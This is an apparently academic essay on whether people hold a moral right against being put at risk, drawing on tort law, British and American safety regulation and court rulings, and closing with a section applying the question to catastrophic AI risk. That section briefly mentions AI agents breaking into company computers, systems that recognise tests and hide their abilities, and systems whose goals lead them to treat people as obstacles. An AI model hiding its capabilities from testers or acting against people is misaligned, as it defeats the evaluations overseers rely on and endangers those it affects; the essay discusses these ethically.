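They argue that a robber should not be allowed simply to pay for what he takes, because he knows whom he is going to rob and could have made an offer, whereas a driver does not know in advance whom he might injure. Criminal punishment stops people from taking what an owner could have refused to sell and paying for it afterwards whenever that suits them. A polluter falls somewhere in between, because he often knows whom he will harm, but some of those people may hold out for more money and prevent an agreement.

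This distinction removes much of the supposed cost of a right against risk. The sleeper can have a veto because the man who plays Russian roulette on him could have woken him and asked. The solvent company can't get a million signatures, so its neighbours may have only a right to payment. McCarthy similarly says that the duty to ask lapses if asking would be too burdensome.

A neighbour could reasonably object that she loses her veto because 999,999 other people live near the plant, even though her risk is the same as if she lived there alone. But if everyone has a veto, any one neighbour can deprive all the others of a payment they want more than the extra safety, and it is hard to see why her right should extend that far. This explains why she should lose the veto, but not why $10 is enough for her. Calabresi and Melamed admit that an official price can be lower than the holder of a right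 would have accepted, and a neighbour who would not have taken less than $1,000 receives $10 like everyone else.

The company also cannot buy consent from everyone at risk, because the neighbours include babies and more will be born after the plant opens. A parent may perhaps accept $10 for a tiny risk to a child, but few people would allow the parent to accept $100,000 for a 1 in 100 risk. Calabresi and Melamed mention the fear that a later generation will inherit an environment it cannot repair, and treat this as a possible reason to limit how much pollution people may agree to.

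They also describe a rule that lawyers had tended to overlook, under which neighbours may stop a polluter but must pay for his losses. In their example, a factory burns cheap coal, dirties the air of a rich district, employs poor workers and sells mainly to the poor. Banning the coal or charging the factory for the damage could put the workers out of work, so it may be better to make the rich homeowners pay for cleaner coal. Under Nozick's principle, people who ban a risky act must likewise compensate those whom the ban disadvantages.

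If the solvent company could remove the danger for $6 million a year, its neighbours could pay $6 each and gain safety they value at $10. But that arrangement treats the company as the holder of the right. Nobody who thinks the sleeper has a claim against the shooter would expect the sleeper to pay the shooter to stop. A defender of the right could accept tax-funded help for the workers without accepting that the neighbours should pay for their own safety.

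### Paying everyone or paying the families

The company could pay each neighbour $10 a year, or it could follow McCarthy's Natural Lottery Rule and pay $10 million for each death it causes. Its expected bill is $10 million a year either way, though paying a million neighbours individually might cost another $3 million.

But the company has to know which deaths it caused. Suppose the solvent causes a cancer that already kills 200 people a year in the area, and raises the expected number to 201. If each family had to prove that the solvent caused the death, the company would never pay. Under McCarthy's proportional rule for such cases, each of the 201 families would get about $50,000.

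So it matters a great deal to this company whether its neighbours have a right against risk. For a firm whose accidents are easy to trace, such as one whose boilers explode, a right against harm already costs about as much as a right against risk. For a firm like this one, whose victims cannot be distinguished from people who would have fallen ill anyway, a right against harm may cost nothing, while a right against risk costs $10 million a year.

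### Lorries, aircraft and medicines

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted about 5,500 deaths in crashes involving large trucks in 2023. Roughly four in five of those killed were not in the truck. That is about 4,400 people in a population of some 335 million, an average yearly risk of 13 in a million. The solvent plant imposes one-thirteenth of that risk.

If individuals could veto risks to themselves, road freight would end, because a truck cannot avoid everyone who withholds consent. Freight could continue if hauliers were charged for the risk instead. Averaged over the more than 300 billion miles American trucks drive each year, a 500-mile journey results in about 0.000007 expected deaths outside the cab. At $14 million per death, the charge would be about $100 on a trip that normally costs over $1,000. Hauliers and their insurers already pay part of this when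 a driver is at fault. Freight would become more expensive, and some loads would go by rail or not be shipped.

A threshold gives an odd result for trucking. The average risk from the whole industry is slightly above 1 in 100,000, but a company with a twentieth of the traffic imposes less than 1 in a million. If people hold the right against each company separately, every company can carry on and owe nothing, although together they expose the public to a risk that would count as an infringement if one firm imposed it. Trucking is thus a real example of McKerlie's case, in which several people each add a small danger to the same victim, and a defender of a threshold has to explain whether companies can divide up the risk in this way.

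Airline passengers choose to fly, so giving them a veto over the risk would cost airlines almost nothing. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, reported 65 deaths per billion passengers on scheduled flights in 2024. That is a risk of about 1 in 15 million for each passenger, which is worth less than a dollar.

People under a flight path have not chosen the risk of a crash, and if each of them could veto it, most airports would close. The UK Department for Transport uses something closer to a threshold. At the ends of busy runways, it restricts new building where a resident's yearly risk of dying in a crash exceeds 1 in 100,000. Where the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, its policy has been that nobody should live there, and it has expected airports to offer to buy the homes. A few households are therefore offered money to leave, while those just outside the line receive no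 such offer.

The right would change medicines least, because doctors already need a patient's consent before treating her, which gives her a veto over the risk. Patients who are still harmed generally receive nothing. The main exception is a scheme for vaccines run by the US Health Resources and Services Administration, which says it has compensated about one person for every million doses distributed. A tax on each dose, of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the awards, so everyone vaccinated contributes and only the injured receive anything. This is close to McCarthy's Natural Lottery Rule, except that the patients, rather than whoever imposes the risk, probably bear much of the cost. But Congress fixed the payment for a death at $250,000 in the 1980s, which is less than a fiftieth of what American officials now use as the value of a statistical life. Recognising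 a right against risk might therefore raise the price of vaccines without stopping anyone from making them.

### What regulators already require

In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The document took a scheme that officials had devised for nuclear power and extended it to other industries. Under this scheme, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a firm must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

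These figures are guidelines and do not give anyone an individual claim. They still seem to be in use, since the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, says its framework does not replace or contradict HSE's. The figures were never meant to apply uniformly. In the earlier document on nuclear risk, which is on ONR's website, officials explained that some industrial hazards are arguably easier to accept than others.

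The solvent plant sits exactly on HSE's lower boundary, so inspectors would not usually press for much beyond ordinary good practice, yet it will kill about one person a year. At the upper limit for the public, it would kill about a hundred. HSE's limits, like a threshold right, apply to the risk to each person and do not by themselves take account of how many people bear it. HSE partly makes up for this with a separate guideline for single accidents, which says the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 50 or more people should be no higher than 1 in 5,000, but this guideline does not cover neighbours who die one at a time.

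The requirement to do what is reasonably practicable is much more like the trade-off rule. Under English case law, a firm may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a plant with a risk between the two levels could prevent one expected death a year by spending $15 million. An ordinary comparison with a $10 million value of life would not justify the expense, but the legal test would probably require it, because $15 million is not grossly more than $10 million. "Grossly" has the same role here as "sufficiently" in McCarthy's rule, and neither word has a numerical threshold.

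Workers also generally cannot waive the limit on their risk in exchange for pay. Someone might gladly take a job with a 1 in 500 yearly risk of death for enough money, but HSE would not normally accept that risk. Anyone who thinks consent always removes a complaint about risk has to regard the limit as paternalistic or doubt that people who take such jobs have much choice.

American regulators put an explicit price on a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, effective March 2026. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and officials raise it as prices and real incomes rise. At the 2025 value, the solvent company would owe each neighbour $14.20, or $14.2 million a year in total.

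The department's analysts use these sums to decide whether a guard rail or a new safety rule is worth its cost. The department doesn't pay the sums to anyone, including the people who remain exposed because a guard rail was too expensive. Someone who believes in a right against risk can say that officials should compensate these people as well as work out whether the risk is justified. Someone who rejects the right can say that working out whether the risk is justified is all that morality requires.

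The figure is also an average, based on what people will give up for a little more safety. It does not measure what one person would accept for certain death, or what a particular neighbour would demand for letting a company endanger her. People often ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If that holds here, $14.20 may be too little even as a fair price.

A right with a price would add to the plant's costs mainly by making it pay for the risk that remains after reasonable precautions. A firm that could halve the risk by spending $5 million a year would break even at the $10 million value, because its payments would fall by the same amount. At the official American value, its payments would fall by $7.1 million, so it would have a financial reason to spend the money even if no inspector required it.

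### Suing before anyone is hurt

Courts have had to decide whether people can sue over a risk that has not yet harmed them. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a credit agency had put a misleading alert on the files of more than 8,000 people, marking them as possible terrorists or serious criminals, and had sent 1,853 of those people's files to businesses. According to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four in June 2021 that only people whom the violation had concretely harmed could seek damages in federal court. The 1,853 could therefore sue over the alerts, but the other 6,332 could not.

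Those 6,332 had argued that the agency put them at risk because it might have sent out their files at any time. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) reports that the majority answered with the example of a woman driving a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she gets home safely, the majority thought, that would ordinarily be a reason to celebrate, not to sue. Oberdiek considers almost the same case, in which a drunk driver narrowly misses a woman who notices nothing, but he concludes that she was wronged.

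The Court left open the possibility of damages if the risk itself causes some separate harm, and said that a person facing a future harm may ask for an order to prevent it. Under these rules, neighbours of the solvent plant who faced a serious and imminent danger could ask a judge to stop it. If the plant closed without making anyone ill, they could not collect $10 for each year they had lived beside it. Thomson could accept this, since an order to prevent harm can rest on a right against harm alone.

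But the decision is poor evidence for her view. It concerns Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to genuine disputes, and the majority said that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact". A company can therefore violate a person's legal right even if that person cannot sue it for damages in federal court. Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that courts had traditionally heard claims about private rights without proof of any further damage. A landowner, for example, could sue a trespasser who had not damaged the land. The law therefore already contains rights that can be violated without causing a loss, and the judges disagreed about which of them federal courts should enforce.

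In the Fourth Circuit case *Sommerville v. Union Carbide* (2025), Lee Ann Sommerville lived near a chemical plant in South Charleston, West Virginia, that two companies had operated in turn between 1978 and 2019. She alleged that she had breathed ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, from the plant. She was not ill, but she wanted the companies to pay for medical monitoring, which means regular tests that would detect a cancer early.

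The trial judge dismissed the claim because he thought *TransUnion* ruled out damages for a mere risk of cancer. Two of the three appeal judges reversed him. They held that Sommerville's injury was the exposure itself together with her present need to pay for tests. They illustrated this with an example from an earlier case, in which a careless motorcyclist knocks a man down and doctors advise tests for a head injury. The tests find nothing, but the motorcyclist should still pay for them.

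The third judge, Chief Judge Albert Diaz, thought that this merely renamed the risk, since nobody could say which of the neighbours would get cancer, if any did. He has a point about the example, because the motorcyclist hit the man, and a person who breathes a gas without noticing has not obviously suffered anything comparable. The majority could answer that the tests cost money in both cases. But then the companies are liable because of that cost, and a neighbour whose risk is too small to need testing has no claim. Hogan Lovells' *Fourth circuit denies rehearing in case with major implications* reports that the full court declined to reconsider the decision, so the case went back to the trial judge.

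West Virginia makes such claims hard to win. A plaintiff must show, among other things, that the defendant wrongfully exposed her to much more of a proven hazard than the general population faces, that this raised her risk of a serious disease, and that she now needs tests she would not otherwise need. The neighbours of the solvent plant would almost certainly fail, because no sensible doctor orders yearly tests for a 1 in a million risk. The requirements are strict for a good practical reason. If a yearly test cost $200, testing a million neighbours would cost $200 million a year, twenty times as much as paying them for the risk.

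Other American courts have refused to go even this far. In October 2025, the Colorado Court of Appeals held in *Smith v. Terumo BCT* that a plaintiff cannot sue solely because a defendant increased her risk of future disease (Dechert 2025). The New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2023 in a case about a plastics plant in Merrimack (Insurance Journal 2023). *New Hampshire Supreme Court Rejects Medical Monitoring Claims* (Inside Class Actions 2023) reports that the court would not let people recover even the money they were already spending on tests, and lists Alabama, Illinois, Kentucky, Michigan, Mississippi, New York and Oregon as having the same rule.

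Jenner & Block's *Vermont Joins Growing Number of States Allowing Medical Monitoring for Alleged Exposure* counts ten states and the District of Columbia whose courts allow medical monitoring claims without a present injury. Vermont allows them by statute. Bloomberg Government's *Monsanto May be Sued Under Vermont Exposure Law, Court Says* (2025) reports that the state's supreme court applied the statute to a company that had sold toxic chemicals to makers of building materials that ended up in schools.

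Georgia's highest court has left open whether people can recover the cost of medical monitoring without a present physical injury. In September 2024, a fire at a Bio-Lab chemical site led officials to order more than 17,000 people to evacuate, and some of them asked the company to pay for medical monitoring although they claimed no such injury. Alston & Bird's *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open* (2026) explains that in *Bio-Lab v. Tartt*, decided on 18 August 2026, the court told the federal trial judge to ask first whether the plaintiffs had any injury that the law recognises. An invasion of property could count, and harm that was "imminent and substantial" could also count at an early stage. Mealey's *Ga. High Court Clarifies Equitable Relief Without Opining On Medical Monitoring* (2026) adds that the absence of a physical injury doesn't by itself rule out a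 remedy. On this approach, a large cloud of toxic smoke might qualify, but the solvent plant's 1 in a million risk almost certainly would not.

### Pollution and the right to life

The European Court of Human Rights has come closer to recognising a right not to be put in danger. *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, decided in January 2025, concerned an area of Campania, near Naples, where criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. People who lived there, some of whom had cancer or had lost relatives to it, complained that the Italian state had known about the problem and done too little. The Court held that Italy had violated Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life.

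The applicants had to show only that they faced a sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable risk to life, not that the pollution had caused any particular illness. The Court held that scientific uncertainty about the exact effects did not excuse the state's inaction. It gave Italy two years to draw up a comprehensive plan, with independent monitoring and a public source of information.

This ruling goes well beyond what the American courts have allowed, but it supports a right against high risks better than a right against all risks. The danger in Campania was grave and long-lasting, it came from illegal acts, and the duty to protect people from the polluters fell on the state. A licensed plant at HSE's lower boundary is a different case, and the Court has generally left governments wide discretion in balancing industry against the people who live near it. Nobody had to work out a price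 for each year of exposure, because the main remedy was a plan to reduce the danger, which costs a polluter or a government something only while there is still a danger to reduce.

The legal systems that recognise a claim before injury have kept its cost down by limiting it to serious exposures and by preferring orders, plans and medical tests to payment for the risk. A right of this kind is therefore unlikely to ruin industry. These systems provide less evidence about the Risk Thesis, because no court has tried to award the neighbours of an ordinary plant their $10 for the risk.

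If legislatures don't require a company to compensate its neighbours for a risk, that is only weak evidence that the neighbours have no moral claim to compensation. Calabresi and Melamed note that it may cost too much to tell everyone a polluter has injured about their rights and get them into court. A legislature could believe that the company owes each neighbour $10 and still refuse to create a million lawsuits over it. Similarly, someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move house wrongs the friend, although no court would hear the case.

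The judgments in favour of plaintiffs are not independent evidence either. The federal appeals court that devised the motorcycle example in 1984 reasoned that making the rider pay would in theory deter carelessness and that it matched widely shared intuitions about justice. The first reason does not depend on a right against risk. The second relies on the same kind of moral judgement that Thomson and McCarthy were trying to explain, so citing the decision in support of that judgement would count it twice.

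## Whether catastrophic AI risk falls under the right, 2023 to 2026

An AI system that could drive humanity extinct endangers everyone alive, whereas the solvent plant endangers a million neighbours. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recalls that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, signed an open letter about this danger in May 2023. Their companies have continued to build more capable systems. If no catastrophe happens, everyone will be in the same position as the sleeper after the hammer fell on an empty chamber.

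Some complaints about AI don't depend on a right against risk. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company has already been harmed, so it has a claim even under Thomson's Harm Thesis. Such break-ins may be evidence of what more capable systems could do, but they don't show whether people have a claim before anything has happened to them.

### Estimates of the danger

According to Häggström, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25% in 2023. In September 2026, one of the company's researchers put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He was responding to a colleague who had resigned and accused the company of acting irresponsibly (McGreevy 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). The departing employee said that AI companies are "gambling with our lives", according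 to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

Other estimates vary widely. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20% over a few decades. Nate Soares, president of the Californian non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction within ten years is more likely than not. Of the AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment, a broader category than extinction alone. Forecasters in a tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

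Another survey asked about much less severe outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the figure was 21.5%. But a catastrophe here can mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cause a loss that large. These percentages are therefore little guide to the chance that everyone will die.

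The figures are judgements, not measurements, because there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Hinton calls his a gut feeling, and Saeri and colleagues say that theirs summarise what experts believe, not how often such things happen. The estimates concern AI development as a whole, so they don't show how much risk any one company adds. Some experts doubt that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. IBTimes UK reports that analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, think that an AI system would need four distinct capabilities to threaten extinction and that people would have time to respond.

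Suppose a company is about to launch a system that has, on the company's evidence, a 1% chance of killing everyone. This figure is lower than any of the extinction estimates above, but it may still greatly overestimate the risk from a single launch.

### The taxi driver

Häggström asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver's choice with the one Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faced in August 2025 when deciding whether to release the GPT-5 model.

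Häggström admits that the taxi driver's case differs from Altman's. Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, the good and bad outcomes of AI are both far larger, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason to hold back. The size of the stakes does not clearly do so, because the possible benefits grow along with the possible losses. The lack of permission matters more for a theory of rights. If the driver jumped the gap after everyone had said no, his passengers would have a complaint even if the car landed safely.

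OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no such catastrophe followed. If the evidence beforehand had supported a serious risk, that outcome would not excuse the company any more than the empty chamber excuses the shooter. Häggström gives an older example from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Some physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought this very unlikely, but in a report dated 1946, after the test had gone ahead in July 1945, they still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so the risk was zero given all the facts but not given what the physicists knew.

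Häggström would not object to a one in a million trillion trillion chance of extinction, since crossing a street may well carry a greater chance of causing it. A chance of 1 in a million already means 8,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. He gives that figure great weight but doesn't think it settles the matter, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because advanced AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström does not name his own limit, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

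He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every launch carried a 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th launch. This is the same problem of repeated small risks, except that a single failure would end the series.

Häggström doubts that present safety tests can show that the risk from an AI system is small. Testers cannot try every situation that a system will meet once millions of people use it. A system that could recognise a test might hide its abilities. Testers also have to run the system before they know whether it is safe to run. So a company whose tests find nothing alarming knows less about the risk it is imposing than someone who has opened a revolver and seen that it is empty.

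Häggström concludes that building ever more powerful AI without being able to offer meaningful guarantees is morally impermissible. He asks for democratic consent, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not ask for everyone's consent, because if each person had a veto, nobody could carry out any large project.

A vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it would not replace individual consent. If four of five people in a house vote to play Russian roulette on the fifth while he sleeps, he still has a complaint. If 60% of humanity voted for the launch, 3.3 billion people would face a risk they had refused. A defender of voting could reply that one decision has to apply to everybody, since nobody can opt out of either the danger or the delay. That is a good reason to decide by vote, but the minority could still object to the result.

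### A human right that states must protect

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause extinction. They rely partly on the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which states should not delay action against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is uncertain. They combine it with the right to life in human rights treaties, which obliges states to prevent deaths as well as not to kill people arbitrarily.

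The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in 2019 that states may violate the right to life by failing to deal with a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has found that states must protect people from natural disasters, so the threat need not come from a person. The duty can also cover threats to people in other countries. Druzin and colleagues infer that governments must assess the danger from AI, license and supervise the companies that create it, and punish those responsible if people die.

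Older cases suggest a narrower duty. In a police protection case, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. Druzin and colleagues answer that courts have since applied the right to life to dangerous activities that had yet to kill anyone, such as operating a waste site. They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the Human Rights Committee considered a danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years away. That case gives them limited support, because the committee did not find that Australia had violated the right to life. The committee also endorsed precaution only for the environment, so extending it to AI is plausible but not settled law.

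These treaties bind states, not private companies. Under them, a person could complain that her government had failed to supervise an AI developer, but not that the developer had endangered her. Thomson thinks that nobody has a claim to be saved, so on her view any duty of the state to protect its citizens would have to come from some special relationship with them. The legal argument shows that a right can protect people against a risk of harm even if the harm never happens, but we still need a moral theory to determine whether the developer wrongs them.

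### What each theory implies about a 1% risk

If people have a right only against harm, nobody can ever bring a justified complaint against the company after the launch. The company infringes no claims if the system kills nobody, and if the system kills everyone, the company infringes 8.3 billion claims but no one survives to complain. Thomson could still say that the launch was wrong because the risk was high and the company had no good enough reason to impose it.

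Thomson's doubts about a right against risk have much less force for catastrophic AI risk. The landowner's log hardly endangered the man in Hong Kong, but a person there is no safer from extinction than someone who lives next door to the AI company. Thomson also thought the log posed a risk of various harms rather than one in particular, whereas the AI system threatens everyone with the same harm, death, and with the same probability. Someone who rejected the right only for these two reasons could accept it in this case.

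Extinction risk also avoids a complication in the river example, where each person's risk was 1 in a million but the chance that somebody would die was 63%. If the only danger is that everyone dies together, the chance that somebody dies is the same 1% that each person faces. Theories that disagree about how to add up small risks to different people therefore have less reason to differ in this case.

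Under McCarthy's Risk Thesis, the launch infringes everyone's right. The expected harm to each person is 100 units on the scale used earlier, where a broken arm counts as 50 and death as 10,000. That is 10,000 times what the Sunday driver imposes on Jones. Whether the company also violates the right depends on how much good it can expect to do.

A threshold theory gives the same answer at 1%, which is a thousand times the 1 in 100,000 risk that many people would call high. It is also a hundred times the yearly risk that British regulators normally allow a firm to impose on a member of the public. The theory is much less helpful below the threshold. If each person's risk were 1 in a million, nobody would have a claim, although the expected number of deaths would be 8,300.

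Song's exception for risks that others may impose in return is dangerous when applied to catastrophic AI risk. A rule that let every company launch a system with a 1% risk of extinction would be reciprocal, but 69 such launches would together carry about a 50% chance of extinction.

Ex ante contractualism compares the expected harm to each person with the loss a ban would impose on someone else, so it has trouble with very large rewards. Many people would accept two broken arms, or 100 units of harm, for a billion dollars. A founder who expected to earn that much from the launch would therefore have a stronger complaint against a ban than any single person has against the risk. The ex post version, discounted by the 1% chance of catastrophe, also gives each victim a complaint of 100 units, so it reaches the same result unless complaints can be added together. A contractualist could say that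 nobody is entitled to profits made by endangering others, but that assumes the others already have some claim against being endangered.

Smith's test is whether a harm would need special explanation if it happened, not how often it happens, so it doesn't require a track record. The toaster is safe in his sense because we understand how it works and what would have to go wrong for it to start a fire. People disagree about how advanced AI works and what would have to go wrong for it to cause human extinction, even though extinction sounds like the most abnormal outcome possible. According to IBTimes UK, some extinction scenarios assume that future systems will outwit humans and have goals that conflict with ours. Anyone who thinks both are unlikely will say that extinction would need a great deal of explaining. Soares thinks a capable system with the wrong goals would naturally treat people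 as obstacles, so in his view survival might need more explaining than extinction.

The test therefore can't settle whether AI is dangerous enough to infringe a right, because one must first decide which account of AI is correct. It also faces the problem of the pressure valve that cracks once in 10 million uses. If a system acquires goals that its developers did not intend, this could be a defect, like the crack, or a normal result of a training process that nobody fully controls. Smith allows for a separate right against high probabilities of harm, which seems to cover this case better.

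Steigleder's theory applies more clearly to catastrophic AI risk. He holds that a risk needs a special reason if the agent cannot control it or if it could kill a great many people at once, and this risk meets both conditions.

Oberdiek's idea that risk reduces autonomy by taking away safe options adds little here. A danger that would kill everyone wherever they were does not make one option less safe than another, as a trap on a path does. It is more like a sponge left inside a patient after surgery, which is dangerous whatever the patient does. One could say that it makes every option slightly worse, but then "losing options" is just another way of describing the chance of death.

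Domination adds a further objection. Suppose people face the same 1% risk in two worlds. In one, a company's board decides to launch. In the other, the board needs permission from a regulator that answers to the public and can refuse. Many people would object more strongly in the first world, even though the risk is the same. Maheshwari and Nyholm can explain this, because in the first world a few people decide without any check whether everyone else will live. But, as in the roulette case, domination does not grow with the size of the risk.

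The board's members would also be risking their own lives, like the taxi driver and unlike the roulette player. This gives them a reason to be careful, but perhaps not a strong enough one. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

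### Why compensation fails

McCarthy's guarantee to pay for any injury is worthless against extinction, because no insurer, heir or court would remain. If a driver kills Jones, by contrast, the driver's insurer can still pay Jones's children.

The company could instead pay everyone in advance. If economists' $10 million value of a statistical life applied, a 1% risk of death would cost $100,000 per person, or $830 trillion for 8.3 billion people, roughly seven times the world's annual output. The true figure could be lower, because people in poorer countries would accept less money, or higher, because people usually want more than a proportional payment for a large risk. Even at a tenth of this price, the company would owe $83 trillion.

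A defender of the company could say that the compensation need not be money, because a system that cured most diseases might be worth more than $100,000 to nearly everyone. This reply is reasonable, but nobody has agreed to the exchange, and the benefits arrive only if the launch goes well. The reply also shifts the argument from compensation to whether the people at risk are better off overall.

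If McCarthy's principle of compensation only says what people owe after infringing a right, the company's inability to pay doesn't show that the launch is wrong. But for Nozick, compensation made it acceptable to cross people's boundaries without their consent. If nobody can pay, the company loses that justification and has to defend the launch entirely by how much good it would do.

### The calculation

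Under the weighted version of the constraint against killing, the company must expect to save T times as many people as it expects to kill, where T is the number of rescues that would justify one certain killing. A 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive means 83 million expected deaths. If T is 100, the company must expect to save 8.3 billion people.

The system can save people only if it does not kill them. If the launch has a 1% risk of killing everyone, the expected number saved is 99% of 8.3 billion, even if everyone would otherwise die and a successful launch would save them all. With a T of 100, the launch just fails the test. The size of the population makes no difference, because it scales expected deaths and expected lives saved equally. No act with a 1% or greater risk of killing everyone can pass when T is 100.

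At a lower risk of 1 in 10,000, expected deaths fall to 830,000, and the company would have to expect to save 83 million people. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), so 83 million is about 16 months of deaths from all causes. Once a system was preventing one death in ten, it would take about 13 years to save that many people.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Lives to save if T is 10 | Lives to save if T is 100 |
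|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 million | 830 million | 8.3 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 830,000 | 8.3 million | 83 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | 83,000 | 830,000 |

The calculation assumes that the case against killing weakens in exact proportion to the probability of death. Tenenbaum denies this. He might say that anyone who knowingly takes a 1% chance of killing everyone is gravely endangering people, and that no commercial benefit could justify it, whatever the calculation shows. Häggström hesitates to rely on the multiplication when the probability is tiny, so the result for 1% is more secure than the result for 1 in a million.

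The calculation also assumes that the people the company endangers are not the people it would save. T is large because most deontologists think that nobody may kill one person for the sake of others. That prohibition does not apply in the same way when someone takes a risk for her own benefit. A surgeon whose operation has a 1% chance of killing the patient does not need to expect to save a hundred other lives. If AI endangers everyone and also stands to help everyone, it is not obvious that T should be 100, or even more than 1.

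Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, which some philosophers think is the worst thing about it. But people who never exist can't hold a right that the company infringes by killing everyone now. A theory based on the rights of living people therefore leaves out a loss that might be much larger than 8.3 billion deaths.

### When those at risk also stand to gain

Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make extinction a serious academic subject, compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. He argues that without superintelligence everyone alive will die, most within a few decades, and that superintelligence might find a way to stop ageing.

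His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, a launch would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 33%.

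These numbers also weaken the calculation with T if one counts years of life instead of lives. A 1% risk of death takes 0.4 expected years from the average person (1% of the 40 they have left). With a T of 100, the company would have to give each person 40 expected years, and on Bostrom's assumptions it gives well over 1,300. The launch would pass the test at any risk up to about 25%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 0.5%. So the conclusion that a 1% risk is impermissible depends on treating extra years as worth much less than the years people already expect, or on doubting that AI would provide them.

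Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, and his later models give less weight to years far in the future. McCarthy suggested that preventing harm may count for more than providing other benefits, and a thousand extra years look more like a benefit than the prevention of a harm. The assumption that a successful AI launch would nearly abolish death is also at least as speculative as the estimates of extinction risk.

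An average also doesn't show who is harmed to produce a benefit. Suppose a launch was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42 (3% of 1,400), yet almost everyone would call this mass murder. Bostrom does not recommend anything like this, and his simple model concerns a risk that everyone shares. The example shows only that raising average life expectancy doesn't answer the complaint of each person who dies.

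The timing of a launch also benefits some people at the expense of others. Suppose that launching today carries a 10% risk, and that ten years of safety research would cut it to 1%. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 90% chance of surviving an immediate launch and a 98% chance of surviving both the wait and the later launch. For an 80-year-old with a 40% chance of living another ten years, waiting would lower the chance of survival from 90% to about 40%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks that giving priority to the worst off usually favours an earlier date. But from the 20-year-old's point of view, by launching today the company is endangering her largely for the sake of others, which is the situation T was meant for.

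Bostrom's argument supports launching the technology much more strongly than it supports racing to launch it. In most of his models, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, when safety research would be most productive. A month's delay would mean about 5 million deaths, or 0.06% of humanity. Even if killing and letting die count equally, the delay is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. A company that skipped such a delay to beat a competitor could not defend that choice by citing the people it hoped to cure.

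The comparison with surgery also ignores that surgeons ask for consent before they operate. A surgeon who operated on a competent adult against her will would violate her rights even if the operation lengthened her life. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also thinks that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

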